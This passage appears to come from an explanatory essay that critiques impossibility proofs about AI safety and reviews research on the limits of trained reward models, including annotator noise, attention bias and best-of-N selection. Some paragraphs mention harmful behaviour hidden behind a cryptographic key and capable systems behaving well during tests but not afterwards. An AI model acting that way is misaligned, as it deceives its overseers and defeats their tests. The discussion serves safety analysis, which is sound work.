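The geometric proof claims that safe networks take up zero volume in parameter space, but it has a gap. It defines a network's safety margin as its distance from unsafe behaviour, requires this margin to be at least ε, and states that the margin changes continuously with the network's parameters. So if a network has a margin of 2ε, all networks with sufficiently similar parameters have a margin above ε and are also safe. Together, these networks take up some volume. Yao's own simulation doesn't suggest zero volume either. Among 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372% (about 186) had a hazard probability below 1%. Finding such a small share of policies by blind search would be inefficient, but training doesn't search for them that way.

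Yao makes a related counting argument. If a system could implement any yes-or-no function of m bits, and only one of these functions were safe, the safe share would be 1 in 2^(2^m). But rarity doesn't make a function hard to find. The paper's example of a safe function outputs 0 for every input, which takes one line of code.

The computational argument is stronger. Yao constructs a system that behaves safely on an input exactly when a given logical formula is true for that input. Verifying that the system is always safe then means verifying that the formula is always true, which no fast algorithm can do for every formula if P ≠ NP. The proof is valid for perfect safety, but it extends only to error rates below 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits.

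Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from powerful systems. That rate is below 2^(−m) only when m is 29 or less, and a 29-bit input has about 540 million possible values, few enough to test exhaustively. For longer inputs, if the error rate refers to random inputs, three billion random tests would reveal a rate above one in a billion with 95% confidence.

The argument about rare disasters is correct for a learner that only waits and watches. Such a learner needs about three million independent observations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event. But a kitchen can learn to avoid giving a resident nuts by asking her or reading her medical notes, without waiting for her to react to them. According to a second version of the argument, no finite dataset can lead a learner to a safe system. This version assumes that safe systems have zero volume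 and that every other system carries at least some fixed risk, but systems close to a safe one might carry arbitrarily little risk.

Yao supports the last two claims in the table with informal sketches. In the storage argument, Yao treats laws and cultural taboos as largely arbitrary and concludes that they exceed any feasible network's capacity, but doesn't estimate the size of either. In the capability argument, Yao claims that training smooths over the sharp exceptions that safety rules require. This may happen in some systems, but showing that it generally does would require measurements.

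According to another theorem, for any list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. A technique that replaces every system with one that always refuses to act is a simple counterexample to the theorem as stated. It makes every system safe, in the paper's sense of producing no harmful output, but it would be useless, so a meaningful theorem would have to require that the system stay capable. Yao requires this in a separate result, in which harmful behaviour is hidden behind a cryptographic key. That result depends on cryptographic assumptions and on someone having hidden the behaviour.

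Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be unrepresentative. Capable systems may search for unusual situations that let them pursue the wrong goal, and they may behave well during tests but not afterwards. A single failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to worry about a system's worst *input*, and they weaken the case for relying on random tests. But the hardness theorem also assumes the worst *system*, one built to encode a difficult formula. Engineers can choose what they build, and may be able to design systems whose safety is easier to check. Yao lists this as a possible response, along with limiting capability and accepting some risk.

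## Which limit trained reward models run into

Theorems can show which limits a learner might run into, but not which one holds back today's reward models. To make a *reward model*, developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to predict which of two responses people prefer. To find out which limit applies, they can change one part of the training at a time and see whether the predictions improve.

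### A test for telling the limits apart

Suppose a reward model predicts 70% of new comparisons correctly. If more labels of the same kind raise that figure, the limit was sample size. If a larger network or longer training raises it with the same labels, the limit was computing power or the network's capacity. If neither helps, the likely causes are noise in people's answers, a misspecified human model, or missing information, meaning that people's preferences depend on something not in the labels or the model's inputs.

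Further experiments can separate these causes. Asking people the same questions again shows how noisy their answers are. If a different model of human choice, fitted to the same labels, predicts new answers better, the old one was misspecified. If predictions improve when the model's input includes who gave each answer, that information was missing.

The test is rough because several limits can apply at once. A larger language model may also have absorbed more knowledge from text, and that knowledge, rather than the extra computation, may explain the improvement. Even if only a large network succeeds, the problem is not necessarily hard in the complexity-theoretic sense, since a better algorithm might get the same result from a small network.

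### More data and larger models

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied both the amount of data and model size. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and counted the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on preference data from other sources.

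| Kind of test | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers | Better predictions at every size | Better predictions |
| Objective: picking correct answers in mathematics, coding and other fields | Consistent improvement only in the largest model | Needed for most of the improvement |
| Subjective: predicting which answer a person or an AI judge liked | No improvement at any size | No clear difference between 7 and 72 billion |

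On the objective tests, data and capacity jointly limited the models. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six tests with more labels. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, so a developer with only that model might have concluded that more labels do harm.

On the subjective tests, neither a larger model nor more training data helped. As training went on, the models relied less on an answer's length, while some evaluators favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that this conflict over style is the cause. After they adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the largest model beat the middle-sized one, except on labels from GPT-4. More data still didn't help, and they leave the reason open.

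Another of their experiments suggests that the forum votes were a poor match for the subjective tests, and that scores on those tests could still improve. They took the 72-billion-parameter model without its forum training and fine-tuned it separately on three preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The resulting models correctly predicted 64.8%, 65.1% and 68.1% of users' votes, respectively, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so size alone may not explain the gain. Starting from the forum-trained model added another 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, so the forum votes had taught it something about subjective preferences.

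These experiments can only measure how well a model predicts labels, because nobody knows the true reward for real people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, avoided this problem by using a simulated annotator, a 70-billion-parameter reward model whose scores they treated as the true reward. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they took the response that a trained model scored highest out of up to 8,192 and looked up its true reward.

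The best gain over an average response grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derive this rate from a simple model in which each response's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of 2M such draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log 2M). This bound holds for every learner, so it is an information-theoretic limit within the model.

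A curve like this is easy to mistake for a plateau. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, but doubling the data again would add less than 3%. Sample size would still be the limit, although a developer who tested it by doubling the data would probably see no effect. (For the smallest model, growth proportional to log M fitted the results about as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the slowdown.)

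The gain grew at about the same rate when the simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model, even though 33.6% of its labels differed from the error-free ones. We would expect this if the learner's model of the human is right. But real annotators may not make errors the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### How often people agree

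Recent datasets show a lot of disagreement, and some of it is between the same person's judgments at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked. Only one answer in each pair used stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 repeats. They did so in 73.9% of repeats where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

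Agreement figures depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, two human annotators gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time but avoided contradicting each other 90.0% of the time. Most of the difference comes from cases where only one of them declared a tie.

Some averages look high because of how they are calculated. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about graphic design, reports that a single rater agrees with the majority of a five-person panel 74.1% of the time, but the majority includes the rater's own vote. Five people tossing coins would score 68.75% by the same formula, so the designers' agreement is weaker than it sounds. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability* (2026) avoids this circularity by splitting the annotators into two groups, estimating the best achievable accuracy from one group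 and testing models on the other.

Splitting a panel can also reveal that the whole panel is close to indifferent. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) divides fifteen listeners into random halves and compares the majority verdicts. The halves agreed on 53% of pairs from commercial speech generators, barely better than chance, and on 81% of pairs of older recordings with obvious defects. The commercial systems were about equally popular overall, so much of this disagreement probably comes from near-ties, where choosing wrongly does little harm.

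### Why agreement caps accuracy but not knowledge

Suppose the resident prefers soup to fish, and each Friday she asks for soup with probability 80%, independently of other weeks. Her answers in any two weeks match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Someone who knew her tastes perfectly would predict soup every week and be right 80% of the time, and no one could do better. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, she values soup log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 units more than fish.

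The kitchen doesn't know any of this at first. It predicts that she will ask for whichever dish she has asked for more often, and it estimates the strength of her preference from the frequencies:

| Past answers | Correct predictions of her next answer | Chance of having identified the dish she prefers | Typical error in the estimated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 80% | Too few answers to estimate |
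| 5 | 77% | 94% | Too few answers to estimate |
| 25 | 80% | 99.96% | 0.5 units |
| 100 | 80% | Over 99.99% | 0.25 units |
| 1,000 | 80% | Over 99.99% | 0.08 units |

The kitchen's predictions stop improving after about 25 answers because her inconsistency limits how well anyone can guess her next one. But further answers show how often she answers against her preference for soup, which indicates how strong that preference is. The kitchen's estimate of its strength therefore becomes six times more precise between 25 answers and 1,000.

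The cap on prediction accuracy also depends on how the slips are distributed across questions. A resident who answers 36% of questions with complete consistency and guesses on the rest also agrees with herself 68% of the time, but nobody could predict more than 68% of her answers. If slips are independent, a self-agreement rate of 68% is compatible with any cap from 68% to 80%.

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 clear preferences from people whose labels it had not trained on. Participants matched their own clear preferences 73.9% of the time, though this figure is uncertain by several points because it comes from only 46 repeats. By the same calculation, that consistency would cap accuracy somewhere between 74% and 85%, so the model may be near the cap or well below it. Existing reward models averaged 58.8%, so noise can't have been the main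 limit on their accuracy.

Researchers can raise the cap by collecting more labels for each test item. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) examines ratings of how safe streets look. With 7.4 ratings per image, even a perfect model could reach a correlation of at most 0.737 with the average rating. The study's estimate of a single rating's reliability implies a maximum of about 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.94 with fifty, even though the streets and people's opinions of them stay the same.

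### Errors that more labels do not remove

Averaging removes only errors that cancel out. The resident in the earlier example, who is swayed by hearing soup first, may give the same answer every week and still mislead the kitchen about what she wants.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies errors that arise because people overlook things. Two answers may split the vote because they are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few readers notice, such as avoiding a subtle factual error. A Bradley-Terry fit treats both cases as a small difference in reward. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

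η + β × (difference in reward),

where the reward is what the person would assign after careful thought. The number β now varies from pair to pair with how much of the difference people notice, and η is a leaning unrelated to the reward, such as a habit of picking the longer answer.

When people notice some strengths more easily than others, a reward model can rank answers wrongly even if the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst, but A's strengths are hard to see. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by their average win rates, which are 60% for A, 64% for B and 26% for C. The fit therefore puts B first, and more labels or a larger network would not correct it.

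If the learner knows how attentive people are and that nothing else biases their choices, it can make up for their inattention with more data. The number of labels it needs to tell which answer is better grows as 1/β², where β measures attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. Xing proves that if the learner knows neither, any reward function can fit the choices when paired with suitable biases. The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about unknown planners.

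Uneven attention can also produce win rates that no set of scores fits. Xing looked for such a misfit in 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena. The part of the log-odds that no scores could explain was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone. Chance would produce so large a share less than 1% of the time. The result weakens when tied votes count as half a win for each side, and pooling different users and prompts could also cause the misfit.

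The misfit is also very small. The best single-score model loses about 0.0034 bits of predictive accuracy per comparison, some of it due to chance, so using one score per chatbot is probably not what limits accuracy on these data. But this check can miss more serious errors. If everyone favors long answers equally, a single-score model can fit the votes perfectly by including length in the score, even though the inferred reward is wrong.

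*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels do not express a preference. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, annotators rated how harmful requests were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 15 points.

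The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors are systematic and so do not cancel out. The scale could explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Conditions during the work may also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for distortions caused by changes in the annotator's state, but does not establish how large these distortions are.

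### Whether modelling the errors helps

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, knowing a person's bias often helped a learner infer her reward. The evidence from real annotators is less direct. When Wang and colleagues adjusted scores for style, the largest model showed an advantage that did not appear in the raw scores. Accounting for a bias can therefore change which model looks best, but the adjusted scores may not be closer to what people want, because some people may have good reasons to like long answers.

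Additional measurements, such as response times, might separate close calls from differences that people overlooked. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits, which is still little. The experiment concerned perception, not preferences, and did not test whether response times improve a reward model.

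Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer is a simpler way to get similar information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that models trained on these graded preferences are better calibrated and make less confident predictions when the preference is slight. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether discarding or down-weighting inconsistent annotators improves the resulting reward models. Even a clear improvement in predicting labels would not settle the question, since a model can also improve by learning to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

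### What a plateau or a high score can hide

An experiment tests only a few learners, so a plateau does not prove an information-theoretic limit. In the earlier example of trays with an odd number of items from a secret list, a learner that relied on a feasible number of approximate averages would stay near 50% accuracy, even though the answers determine the list.

Progress can also resume unexpectedly. The training loss of Wang and colleagues' largest model fell gradually until about 12.6 million comparisons, then dropped suddenly. Extrapolating the curve from the first 12 million comparisons would have missed this drop.

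The choice of comparisons matters as well as their number. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a result that learning from finite data depends on how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the options. A few thousand labels that link previously unconnected options could help much more than a million additional labels on the same kind of easy choice.

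High accuracy on new comparisons is no better proof that a model has found the true reward. The new comparisons usually come from the same annotators and the same kinds of prompts, so they contain the same biases. Even without bias, comparisons reveal only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. An average can also hide uneven performance. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model correctly predicted 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. A model can also pick the best answer but rank answers inconsistently when the wording of a prompt changes, so *RMGAP* (2026) tests for both.

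Errors that are rare in a test can become common once developers use the reward model to select responses. Suppose a model scores every response correctly except for one in a thousand, which is terrible but gets the highest possible score. The model will be right on about 99.8% of random comparisons. But if a developer generates 8,192 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 99.97% chance that they include at least one terrible response, in which case the developer will keep a terrible one.
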